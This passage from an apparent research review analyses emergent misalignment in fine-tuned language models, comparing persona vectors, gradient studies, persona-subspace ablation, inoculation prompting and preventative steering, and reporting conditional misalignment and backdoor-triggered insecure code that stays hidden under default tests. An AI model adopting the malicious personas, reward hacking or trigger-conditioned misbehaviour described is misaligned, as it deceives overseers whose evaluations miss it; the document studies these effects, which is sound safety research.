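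Although extracting an evil vector from the original gpt-oss-20b failed, a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model, though some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. Failure to extract a vector is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the trait. Natural traits are difficult for a different reason, which is that the behaviour has little room to increase however far the activations move. All nine traits of the kind wanted in an autonomous agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

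### Moved to another character, or worse at keeping characters apart

In all these measurements, a model has a position in a space of characters, and fine-tuning moves it. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the space, making the model worse at representing characters as distinct. On their account, some of the model's misaligned answers reflect confusion between characters more than the adoption of a villainous one.

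The shift formula cannot distinguish a model that has moved towards evil from one whose prompted characters have become more alike. Suppose the original model's activations project to 0 on the evil vector under a helpful prompt and to 10 under an evil prompt. After fine-tuning, the unprompted model is at 4. If it has moved towards evil, the prompted characters could still be at 0 and 10. If the characters have become more alike, they might be at 4 and 6. The shift is 4 in both cases, but extracting the vector again from the fine-tuned model would give a length of 10 in the first case and 2 in the second.

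Costa and Vicente looked for collapse in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, each in its original form and after training on insecure or secure code. Every version answered a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times in each of 100 roles. Training on insecure code moved the answers towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of extreme ratings rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. The answers also became less repeatable within a role. The measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of this instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

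They examined activations in Qwen3-235B, using 1,000 role prompts. For each layer they computed the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions carry the variation between roles:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² ÷ Σ λ_i²

The λ_i are the variances along the principal directions. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9. Moving every role by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards evil cannot lower it. At the final layer, the ratio fell 10.5% from the original model to the insecure-code model, about 7 percentage points more than it fell in the secure-code model. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point.

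This is weak evidence for collapse as the main explanation. It comes from one training run per condition, and both runs badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, with coherence falling from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code and to 45.6 after secure code. An uneven move towards a villain could also lower the ratio. GPT-4o provides better behavioural evidence, because its coherence stayed above 95 and it made no errors on a neutral task with the same answer format. Costa and Vicente also found that an original model playing a toxic character gives low ratings to care and fairness, whereas most of the insecure-code models rated nearly everything highly, which does not look like adopting one villainous character.

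The two explanations are compatible. Confusion alone does not easily explain the ablation result, since removing one direction halved misalignment while removing a random direction had no effect. But a framed model could show a small shift along the evil vector because its characters have become less distinct. The tools already described could test for this by extracting the vector again after fine-tuning, in both the framed model and its domain-matched control.

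## How a frame changes the training signal

Fine-tuning changes a model through thousands of small updates, and activation shifts and persona vectors measure only their combined effect. Researchers can also examine a single update. For each training example, fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the change to every weight that would lower the loss fastest. If a frame alters what a model learns, the framed and unframed versions of an example should produce different gradients, even before fine-tuning begins.

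### Why identical targets make gradients comparable

The loss on a response y after a prompt x is

L(x, y) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the response's token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. Two datasets with different responses can differ in loss for many reasons, such as length or vocabulary. When the responses are identical, every term in one sum has a counterpart for the same token at the same position in the other, so any difference must come from the prompt.

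Gradient descent raises the score of the target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. Suppose the token that introduces a security flaw has probability 0.02 after a plain request for code and 0.5 after a teacher's request for vulnerable code. With the teacher's request, the loss on that token is 0.69 instead of 3.91, and 1 − p is 0.5 instead of 0.98, so training raises the token's score about half as much.

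However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frame's meaning. The gradient for a weight matrix depends on both the prediction error and the activations entering that matrix. Those activations depend on every word of the prompt, so even an irrelevant sentence about the weather would change the gradient. To attribute a difference to intent, an experiment needs a placebo frame of similar length and vocabulary.

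### Insecure and educational code

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the losses and gradients that the insecure-code dataset and its educational version produce in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The loss comparison used the first 64 response tokens of 6,000 examples from each dataset. The gradient comparison used 400 examples from each and one weight matrix, the output projection of the last attention layer, which gives about 26 million numbers per example. Giordani subtracted the mean gradient across both datasets and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of examples. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, while gradients from different datasets were mostly unrelated or negatively correlated. Giordani concludes that the two frames produce distinct and potentially opposing learning signals.

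The word "opposing" is too strong, because subtracting a shared mean can create the opposition. Suppose every insecure example has the gradient (10, 1) and every educational example has (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either dataset would move the weights in almost the same direction. The shared mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The result shows that the frame shifts the gradients consistently, by an amount that is noticeable relative to the variation between examples, but not that the two datasets would train the model in opposite directions. The cosine similarities before subtracting the mean would be more informative about that.

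The prompts also differ in ways other than intent. Both of the educational samples that Giordani prints end with the same note about intentional vulnerabilities, and both are longer than their plain counterparts. The study had no placebo frame. Giordani argues in the main text that the prompts are well matched, but concedes in an appendix that structural differences between the datasets could drive the effect. The comparison is evidence against the strong version of frame-independent learning, but it cannot show which part of the frame matters. It also doesn't test Giordani's broader thesis that insecure code erodes earlier safety training.

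### A persona subspace from identical text

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses interventions as well as gradients. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and all its measurements come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The study begins by looking for a representation of character in the untouched model. The persona vectors of the previous section come from answers written under different prompts, so they can pick up differences in wording. Nadaf has the model write one answer to each question under a neutral prompt, then runs the model over that answer twice. One system prompt describes the writer as dangerously reckless, and the other describes the same writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer tokens are identical, any difference in their activations must come from the system prompt. (It may still reflect the prompt's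 wording or length as well as the character described.)

Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The main directions of difference in each domain form a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. If the columns of U_a and U_b are k perpendicular directions of length one, the overlap between two subspaces is

overlap = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² ÷ k

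Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random subspaces in d dimensions, it averages k/d, which is 4/5,120 = 0.00078 here. The six pairs of domains had overlaps of 0.479 to 0.545, with a mean of 0.513, which is 657 times the average for random subspaces.

The persona prompts share a sentence template across domains, which probably inflates that ratio. Nadaf also built style subspaces from contrasts such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and these overlapped more than the persona subspaces did, at 0.801. Topic subspaces overlapped at 0.455. Overlap across domains therefore doesn't distinguish character from style.

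A better test is whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Nadaf combined the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core at 0.182 and the topic core at 0.097, both below a limit of 0.30 fixed in advance. By this measure, about 82% of the persona core lies outside style. The overlap with style is still more than a hundred times the chance level of 0.0016, so the reckless writer has a partly distinctive style. The test makes it unlikely that the persona core is merely a matter of register, but Nadaf acknowledges that other style contrasts could give a different result.

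### The first update

To measure what fine-tuning does at the start, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer a⁺ with an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length for each of 195 prompts unrelated to the training data. The margin for prompt q is

M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)

so it rises as the model comes to favour the misaligned answer. With the common optimiser Adam, the first update is essentially determined by the sign of each entry in the gradient. The push towards misalignment is therefore

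push = ⟨∇M, −sign(∇L)⟩

where L is the training loss and the brackets denote a dot product over all trainable weights. The persona subspace doesn't appear in this formula. Although the paper presents the result as evidence that fine-tuning uses the subspace, it measures only a push towards certain answers.

The first update on insecure code pushed about 7% harder than the first update on the educational version. Nadaf sorted the prompts into 75 groups, and the difference was positive in 69% of them, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The results for other kinds of text are less consistent. The table gives the cosine between each update and the direction that raises the margin fastest.

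| Text used for the first update | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Educational version | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with responses no longer matched to prompts | 0.0317 |
| None (random direction) | 0.000003 |

Harmless chat pushes the model towards misaligned answers harder than insecure code does, and mismatched code pushes hardest. Almost any training text seems to push the model this way at first, for reasons that Nadaf doesn't identify. The absolute size of the push therefore doesn't show whether the data are harmful. Only the difference between frames might be informative, and the educational comparison, like Giordani's, lacks a placebo.

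The first update predicts how far a group of prompts will move later in training, but mostly because some prompts are easier to move than others, whatever the data. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on each dataset with three random seeds, and the initial push on a group of prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the group's margin later rose. The push computed from one dataset predicted the rise under the other nearly as well. After 375 steps, the average margin had risen by 39.5 nats (units of natural log-probability) with insecure code and by 35.0 with educational code.

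The sampled answers don't show the expected difference. Insecure code produced misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and educational code produced 4.5% to 8.0%. So this model doesn't reproduce the effect that made the educational dataset interesting, and a small tilt in its first update cannot explain why GPT-4.1 behaves differently. The tilt may be larger in models where the frame reduces misalignment, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

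Nadaf's inoculation experiment has a better control, a scrambled frame of the same length. Compared with this control, a frame that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push from the first update. The scrambled frame's own effect was only about a tenth as large, so length alone doesn't explain the reduction. However, Nadaf didn't train models with the unscrambled frame and test them afterwards. That check would be valuable because the first update gave a misleading picture of the educational models' answers.

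### Removing and injecting the subspace

The strongest results come from interventions on models trained on unframed risky financial advice. In these experiments, Nadaf extracted a separate persona subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers, projected it out at every token throughout fine-tuning, and turned the projection off before testing.

| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Rate in the comparison |
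|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace projected out during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no projection |
| Random subspace projected out during training | 27.5% | 27.7% with no projection |
| Persona subspace projected out of a finished model as it answers | 17.7% | 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Persona component removed from weight updates only | 26.6% | 26.7% with the updates left alone |

The first result held up under several changes. After a second pass through the data, misalignment was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. Under BLOCK-EM's penalty, by contrast, misalignment returned with longer training. The subspace overlaps the model's assistant direction, with a mean cosine of 0.565, but removing that overlap first still gave 0.0% misalignment.

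Adding the subspace's leading direction had the opposite effect. Nadaf added it to the activations of the original model, which had never been fine-tuned, at 10% to 30% of a typical activation's length. Misalignment rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers were still coherent. A random direction produced no misalignment over the same range. When Nadaf added the leading direction at 50% of the typical length, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

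Projecting out the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The share of bad answers on the training topic, which Nadaf calls narrow adherence, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had set a maximum drop of 0.05 in advance. The claim is that fine-tuning recruits a structure responsible for *broad* misalignment. Because the bad financial advice disappeared too, the intervention may instead have removed the model's ability to learn any bad character, or prevented it from learning bad answers at all.

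The score cannot distinguish these possibilities. Narrow adherence is calculated from the same alignment rating as the main result, with a cut-off of 50 instead of 30, so anything that makes answers much more aligned pushes it towards zero. A harmless fine-tune kept an adherence of 1.000 under the projection, but the scoring makes that almost inevitable too. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice may be part of the disposition the subspace represents. That is plausible, but if so, the projection doesn't cleanly separate the narrow habit from the broad character. Testing whether the projected model can still portray a harmful character on request would help, but Nadaf didn't do this.

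The result also differs from that of successful framing, which lets educational and inoculated models keep their narrow habits. Projecting out the persona subspace therefore imitates a frame poorly, even if both prevent broad misalignment.

The random control is also flawed because a random four-dimensional subspace contains only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, while the persona subspace contains considerably more. Some of the difference could therefore come from removing directions the model uses heavily. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses just as much. The injection result avoids the problem of lost narrow behaviour, but it shows only that the direction can produce misalignment, not that fine-tuning depends on it.

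Nadaf interprets the subspace as the model's representation of who is writing. On this view, bad advice is evidence about the author, and a model that infers a reckless author will give reckless answers on other subjects too. Bad advice on more varied subjects should then be stronger evidence. To test this, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains and compared the resulting model with a merger of four separately trained adapters. The jointly trained model favoured misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the merged one. But after subtracting the change for aligned answers, the difference was −9.2 nats, and the judged answers were inconclusive, so the experiment only weakly supports the author theory.

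### Explaining away

If bad answers are evidence about their author, a frame can weaken that evidence by supplying another cause for them. People then say that the frame "explains away" the trait. The term comes from probability theory, where learning that one possible cause of an observation is present makes a competing cause less likely.

Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in its code 90% of the time, and an ordinary assistant does so by accident 5% of the time. If nobody asked for a flaw, seeing one raises the probability of malice from 1% to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%. If a teacher asked for the flaw and both kinds of assistant would comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%.

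Gradient descent can have a similar effect through the loss, without calculating these probabilities explicitly. A prompt that makes the bad answer likely leaves less prediction error for training to correct. Tan and colleagues propose that inoculation works this way, by making the trait less surprising and so reducing the pressure to change the model globally.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formal version for training on preferences. Reward training with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀ has the ideal solution

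π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. They treat the reward as a sum of terms log c_i(x, y), where c_i is a classifier's score for concept i in the response. A prompt P explains an unwanted concept u to the extent that

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

If the reward requires a change of (1/β) log c_u and the prompt already produces λ log c_u of it, the model only has to learn the remaining (1/β − λ) log c_u during training. With β = 1 and λ = 0.8, that is a fifth of the full change.

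This calculation determines how the model should answer with the prompt. The account then assumes that the learned remainder carries over unchanged when the prompt is removed, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A network could learn one change for prompts like P and another for everything else, which is conditional learning. The account also simplifies by assuming that the concepts contribute independently.

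Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by adding one of five traits, such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, to 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Inoculation prompts, steering during training and a correction to the reward all substantially reduced the trait, though by different amounts. This makes it reasonable to regard them as related methods but doesn't show that they work the same way inside the model.

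Some of the best evidence for explaining away comes from a less formal experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to associate an assistant called Alice with answers in capitals and one called Bob with answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on the new association worked as an inoculation after this training but not before. The prompt's wording was the same, so the difference must depend on what the model had learned to associate with it.

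Their backdoor experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained GPT-4.1 on data with insecure code after a special trigger and secure code otherwise. The general evil-assistant prompt, which works well when all the code is insecure, gave much less protection. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when an unusual token appears worked far better. Explaining away predicts this result, because the general prompt doesn't accurately describe the half of the data that contains secure code.

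### Inoculation and preventative steering compared

Preventative steering, which adds a trait vector during training and removes it afterwards, looks like another form of inoculation. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 4,681 openly malicious answers. For each example, they drew the inoculation prompt at random from a set of three. They set the strength of each method so that both interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals.

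They measured the gradient with respect to the activations rather than the weights:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Here v is the evil persona vector. A positive value means training pushes the activation towards evil, and a negative value means training pushes it away from evil. In the table, the loss and cosine come from the model before training, with the prompt or vector in place. The evil score, from 0 to 100, comes from the trained model without either.

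| Added during training | Loss per response token | Cosine with evil vector | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | +0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Evil prompts | 3.358 | +0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | +0.0145 | about 87 |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The evil prompts lower the loss by 0.345, which makes the average response token about 1.4 times as likely. They also almost eliminate the push along the evil vector. Neutral prompts do neither and barely protect the model. Explaining away predicts this difference between evil and neutral prompts.

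Preventative steering provides similar protection while *raising* the loss. It reduces the loss only at strengths up to about 1, with a minimum at 0.75, yet protection keeps improving beyond that. At strength 1 the evil score after training is 63.3, and at strength 9 it is 2.8. The gradient helps explain why. If ε is the steering strength and h_t is the activation at token t, the chain rule gives

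dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∂L/∂h_t, v⟩

At the strength that minimises the loss, this sum is zero. Above that strength, the vector adds more of the trait than best fits the data, and training shifts the weights the opposite way. If a displacement of 3 fits the data best and the experimenter adds 5, training shifts the weights to contribute −2, which remains after the vector is removed.

The finished models are consistent with this. Compared with the original model, activations had moved along the evil vector by +5.7 after undefended training, +2.2 after inoculation and −7.0 after steering. Steering could also remove malice that a model had already acquired. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly malicious model on more malicious data, its evil score ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without. The three-prompt bank lowered it by 0.7 points. In a moderately malicious model, single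 fixed prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 28.2 for steering.

Inoculation's effect on the gradient is also more spread out than steering's. A single direction accounts for 65.2% of steering's change to the gradient, measured by squared length, but only 38.9% of inoculation's.

To test whether the component along the evil vector matters, the group altered it during one pass through the data. Forcing it to always point away from evil reduced the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards evil on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, though the model also became much less coherent. The direction clearly has a causal effect on the trait, but deleting the component in an undefended model left the score at 89.6, so training could produce the trait in other ways. Nadaf similarly found that removing the persona component from weight updates had no effect,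 although the two experiments changed different gradients.

Deleting the component weakened preventative steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. With inoculation, the score was 1.2 before the deletion and 1.1 after. Inoculation slightly reduces the gradient's push along the evil vector, but its protection doesn't depend on that reduction, so a researcher who tracked only this vector could misidentify what protects the model.

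The comparison also covered six traits in this model and the evil trait in three others. Steering shifted the gradient further than inoculation in all nine settings, but a larger shift didn't mean better protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the evil score was 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after steering. Most of the detailed tests, including the gradient manipulations, covered one trait in one 7B model.

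### What would refute explaining away

A lower average loss is consistent with explaining away, but it may have another cause. The evil prompts used by Grant and colleagues contain words such as "harm" and "suffering", which may just make the same vocabulary more likely in the answers. Explaining away requires the prompt to make the *trait* more expected, so the loss should drop much more for tokens that express malice than for other tokens. Grant and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

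In the simple version of the account, the reduction in loss on those tokens determines how well a prompt protects the model. Two prompts that reduced the loss equally would refute this if only one of them protected the model, and so would a prompt that protected well without making the trait any less surprising. Some existing results are already hard to reconcile with the account. Wichers and colleagues reduced cheating in a coding model even though none of their prompts had brought out cheating beforehand. Grant and colleagues found that evil scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 across prompts about sycophancy. Some of those prompts may have made malicious answers more likely, but this is speculation without the loss for each prompt.

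Another difficulty is that a larger prompt bank can give less protection. When Grant and colleagues trained on sycophantic answers, single fixed prompts reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while a bank of three reduced it only to 41.1. If each prompt makes the trait about equally expected, mixing three of them shouldn't weaken the protection so much. The result looks more like conditional learning, since a fixed prompt is a more reliable cue to which the model can attach the trait.

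The two mechanisms could operate together. A prompt might explain part of the trait at the start, and training might then strengthen the association between the two, so that the prompt explains more. Measuring the loss on trait tokens with and without the prompt at several points during training would show whether this happens. If the gap widens because the trait becomes more likely only when the prompt is present, the model is learning the trait conditionally. If explaining away were the only mechanism, restoring the prompt after training would produce no more of the trait than the same prompt produces in the original model.

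## What a model trained with an inoculation prompt still contains

Several groups have restored the training prompt, or used some other frame, after training to see whether the bad behaviour returns. Some of their models then misbehave far more than the original model does with the same prompt, so training changed them in a way that doesn't show in their default answers. It is harder to tell how large that change is, and whether training without a frame produces the same one.

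### Misalignment that returns with the frame

Dubiński and colleagues reran their educational-code experiment with three more GPT-4.1 models, trained on insecure code with educational requests. The models gave misaligned answers 0.6% of the time by default and 7.3% of the time when the question came with a classroom cue. With the cue, the rate reached 25.2% for the question about ruling the world and 20.5% for the question about gender roles. In the group's main experiment, models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the cue, so the cue alone doesn't cause the misalignment. The group uses the term "conditional misalignment" for misaligned behaviour that is absent by default and returns in contexts resembling the training context.

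A system prompt that only slightly resembles the training prompt can still bring out misaligned answers. The group also trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the evil-assistant sentence as the system prompt. Harmless system prompts about truthfulness or directness then brought out misaligned answers from these models, but not from the original model or from models trained on secure code.

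Another experiment shows more clearly that training itself can create the condition. GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question included the formatting instruction from those 90 examples. Adding a sentence about role-play as a system prompt reduced this to zero. In nine of ten training runs that used the same sentence as the inoculation prompt, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler by default but nearly always did when the sentence was restored. Inoculation failed in the other run. Sentences with the opposite meaning also triggered the claim, as did some that shared only a few words with the original, but the rate for a single trigger could be zero in one run and 90% in another. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases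 brought the name back.

Conditional misalignment can occur without a frame. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% by default, even with 90% insecure code, but was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.1% and 43.3%. The researchers suggest that a model can reduce its training loss by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to features of the context, and that interventions such as inoculation mostly reduce the change in general tendencies.

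### When the model writes the training answers

Much less misalignment returns if the model wrote the training answers itself. The insecure code in the standard dataset came from another model, Anthropic's Claude. In the same rerun, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write insecure code in response to the educational requests, then trained it on that code. The misalignment rate with the classroom cue fell from 7.3% to 0.05%. Models trained on the self-written code with plain requests still gave misaligned answers 26.2% of the time by default, so the code itself could still cause misalignment.

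Explaining away predicts this combination. A model that already writes such code when a teacher asks for it has little to learn from examples of such requests. It predicts code written by another model less accurately, which leaves more error for training to reduce while the teacher's request is in the prompt. On this reading, the request explains part of the behaviour, and the model learns some of the rest as conditional on the request.

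For a finer test, the group collected false answers to trivia questions from five models and ranked them by how improbable they were for DeepSeek-V3.1 before training. The group then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the answers with an inoculation prompt and tested it with the prompt in place. The misalignment rate was 0.2% after training on the most probable answers, 8.7% for the fourth rank and 7.4% for the least probable. Models trained without inoculation but tested with the same prompt had rates of 17.9% to 24.9%, with no increase as the answers became less probable.

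Qwen3-32B followed the same trend, from 2.7% at the first rank to 15.8% at the fourth. But in a simpler comparison, it did about as badly after training on its own false answers (15.1%) as on DeepSeek's (16.1%). The researchers had discarded answers that were too long or contained words starting with a particular letter, so that the model would have something to learn. This filter may have made Qwen's answers less typical of it, but DeepSeek benefited greatly from training on its own answers under the same filter.

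The result may help explain why inoculation works well in Anthropic's production training, where the company reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated with the prompt in place. Anthropic tested the models without the prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how much misalignment would return if the prompt were restored.

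### Prompts unrelated to the data

A training prompt can suppress a trait even if it doesn't explain the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven experiments from the two original inoculation papers and added fixed prompts with irrelevant content, such as a fact about a planet. They describe the suppression as conditionalisation, which means that a model shows a trait much more strongly when the prompt contains a pattern from its training examples than across varied prompts that lack the pattern.

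The irrelevant prompts strongly suppressed traits in an experiment that taught two styles at once, and moderately reduced emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking. But in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, they made the traits spread further, and one coding experiment was inconclusive. Each condition had a single training run. Training with one bland system prompt and testing with another also lowered the measured misalignment. This is a problem for any comparison between inoculated and ordinary models, because removing the inoculation prompt also makes the test less like training.

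Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which keep the meaning but remove the fixed pattern. The traits they wanted the model to keep mostly returned, but so did most of the misalignment in the misalignment experiments. Explaining away alone doesn't predict this, just as it doesn't predict what happened with the prompt banks that Grant and colleagues tried. Riché and Warncke still think successful inoculation mainly acts on the unwanted trait, and that conditionalisation contributes an amount they couldn't determine.

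In other experiments, meaning mattered more. Tan and colleagues' placebo and string of symbols gave no protection. In a much larger experiment with a similar result, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), a base model with 120 billion parameters was trained on synthetic documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token, in which AIs may misbehave. The model was then fine-tuned on risky advice with system prompts that placed it in this mode. When tested without those prompts on questions unrelated to the advice, it gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but never trained on the documents did so 41% of the time, no better than one fine-tuned with no system prompt.

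A distinctive prompt doesn't always suppress misalignment, even when it is present throughout training and absent in testing. Teaching the model a meaning for the prompts didn't fully confine misalignment to them, since similar cues brought some of it back. The benefit also didn't appear reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting performed at least as well.

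The abstract of *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, prompts that brought out the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was present during testing. This is further evidence that the prompt does not only switch a fully learned trait on and off, since restoring the prompt should then remove all the protection.

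Selective inoculation, which adds the prompt only to the bad examples in a mixed dataset, makes conditionalisation easier to spot. A forum post describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on answers in capital letters, half of them malicious. Putting the evil-assistant prompt on the malicious half suppressed the malice and preserved the capitals better than putting it on every example. When the wanted trait was citing sources, selective prompting made little difference. An irrelevant prompt on the malicious half also seemed to work, but its protection weakened when the experimenters replaced the model's default system prompt with another neutral one at test time. The default prompt had accompanied the good examples in training and had apparently become a cue for good behaviour. With the evil-assistant prompt, the malice stayed low under both test prompts. These results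 come from one training run per condition and 20 test questions per trait.

### Six models and one direction

All of this evidence is behavioural. The most direct evidence about an inoculated model's internals comes from a single-author forum post from August 2026, which compares five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the original. Four were trained on the same bad medical advice through rank-one adapters, with identical settings apart from the system prompt. The fifth was trained on correct medical advice.

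The post reports misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine. A judge also scored answers to new medical questions from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the bad advice taught in training. The judge scored answers given with no prompt and answers given with the training prompt restored.

| Model | System prompt in training | Misaligned answers, no prompt | Bad-advice score, no prompt | Bad-advice score, prompt restored |
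|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unframed | None | 37.4% | 0.765 | – |
| Evil prompt | The evil-assistant sentence | 3.6% | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| Neutral facts | One of three short facts | 14.3% | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| Paraphrases | One of 2,500 rewordings of the evil sentence | 16.7% | 0.292 | 0.762 |
| Good advice | None | 4.0% | – | – |
| Original | No training | 3.7% | – | – |

The evil prompt reduces misalignment the most, bringing it down to the original model's level. But part of its advantage over the neutral facts may come from using one fixed sentence, where the model trained with the facts had three. The 2,500 paraphrases of the evil prompt work no better than the facts. Damage from training doesn't explain the framed models' lower misalignment, since all three scored about 75% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The original model scored about the same, while the unframed model fell to 69.4%.

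Subtracting the original model's mean activation at layer 24 from the unframed model's gives a direction that can be removed to test its effect. Projecting it out of the unframed model reduced misalignment from 24.9% to 3.9% and slightly improved coherence, while projecting out a random direction of the same magnitude reduced misalignment only to 21.1%. The direction is therefore causally involved in misalignment, but because it is measured relative to the original model, it also reflects medical training in general.

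### The choice of reference

The author reports each model's position as a suppression score:

suppression = (unframed model's projection − this model's projection) ÷ (unframed model's projection − reference model's projection)

A score of 0 means the model is as far along the direction as the unframed model, and a score of 1 means it is no further along than the reference. The reference matters because more than half of the distance between the original and unframed models comes from training on medical questions and answers, not from misalignment. If the original model is at 0 and the unframed model is at 100, the model trained on good advice is at about 61, although it answers as cleanly as the original.

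With no prompt, the evil-prompt model is at 28.6. Measured against the original model, its suppression is (100 − 28.6) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.714, as if some of the misalignment remained. Measured against the good-advice model, whose more exact position is 61.2, it is (100 − 28.6) ÷ (100 − 61.2) = 1.84, as if the model had overcorrected. Neither figure cleanly measures character. The score above 1 probably means that the inoculated model shows little of its medical training when the prompt is absent, which agrees with its bad-advice score of 0.048. It doesn't mean that the model is better aligned than the one trained on good advice.

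The author then restored the training prompts. Any system prompt shifts activations, so the reference models received the same prompts.

| Model | No prompt, against original | No prompt, against good advice | Prompt restored, against original | Prompt restored, against good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil prompt | 0.714 | 1.840 | 0.364 | 0.504 |
| Neutral facts | 0.591 | 1.523 | 0.450 | 0.532 |
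| Paraphrases | 0.512 | 1.320 | 0.391 | 0.518 |

Relative to the good-advice model, all three are between 0.50 and 0.53. Restoring the prompt brings back about half of the displacement between bad and good medical advice.

Changing the reference moves the zero point of the scale but not the direction, so the scores still mix the effects of medical training with misalignment. A better test would use the difference between the bad-advice and good-advice models as the direction.

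### Does the model learn misalignment "exactly as usual"?

The post concludes that the inoculated model learns to be misaligned "exactly as usual" and that the training prompt acts as a switch. The bad-advice scores come closest to supporting this, because all three framed models match the unframed one when their training prompts are restored. But a model told to be evil may give bad medical advice without having learned to do so, and the post reports no score for the original model under the evil prompt. The neutral-facts model is better evidence because a trivial fact gives it no reason to give bad advice. Its score rises from 0.473 to 0.772 when its prompt is restored, so much of the narrow habit it learned depends on the prompt.

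The internal signature doesn't support "exactly", since only half of it returns. Training under a prompt may produce a weaker change of character, or some of the change may lie along directions that the layer-24 measurement misses. A planned test of how easily each model could be steered into misalignment might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the models' answers became incoherent before they became misaligned.

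Behaviour under the restored prompts provides the sharpest contrast. These tests used the eight standard questions, with 1,000 answers to each.

| Model | No prompt | Training prompt restored | Original model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil prompt | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The last column shows that the original model misbehaves just as much under the evil prompt as the model trained with it does. The prompt alone could therefore explain the trained model's 36.8%, though hidden misalignment from fine-tuning may also contribute. If the prompt already produces nearly as much misalignment as this kind of model can show, a learned trait could add little. Giving the unframed model the same prompt would show whether such a ceiling exists, but the author didn't test this.

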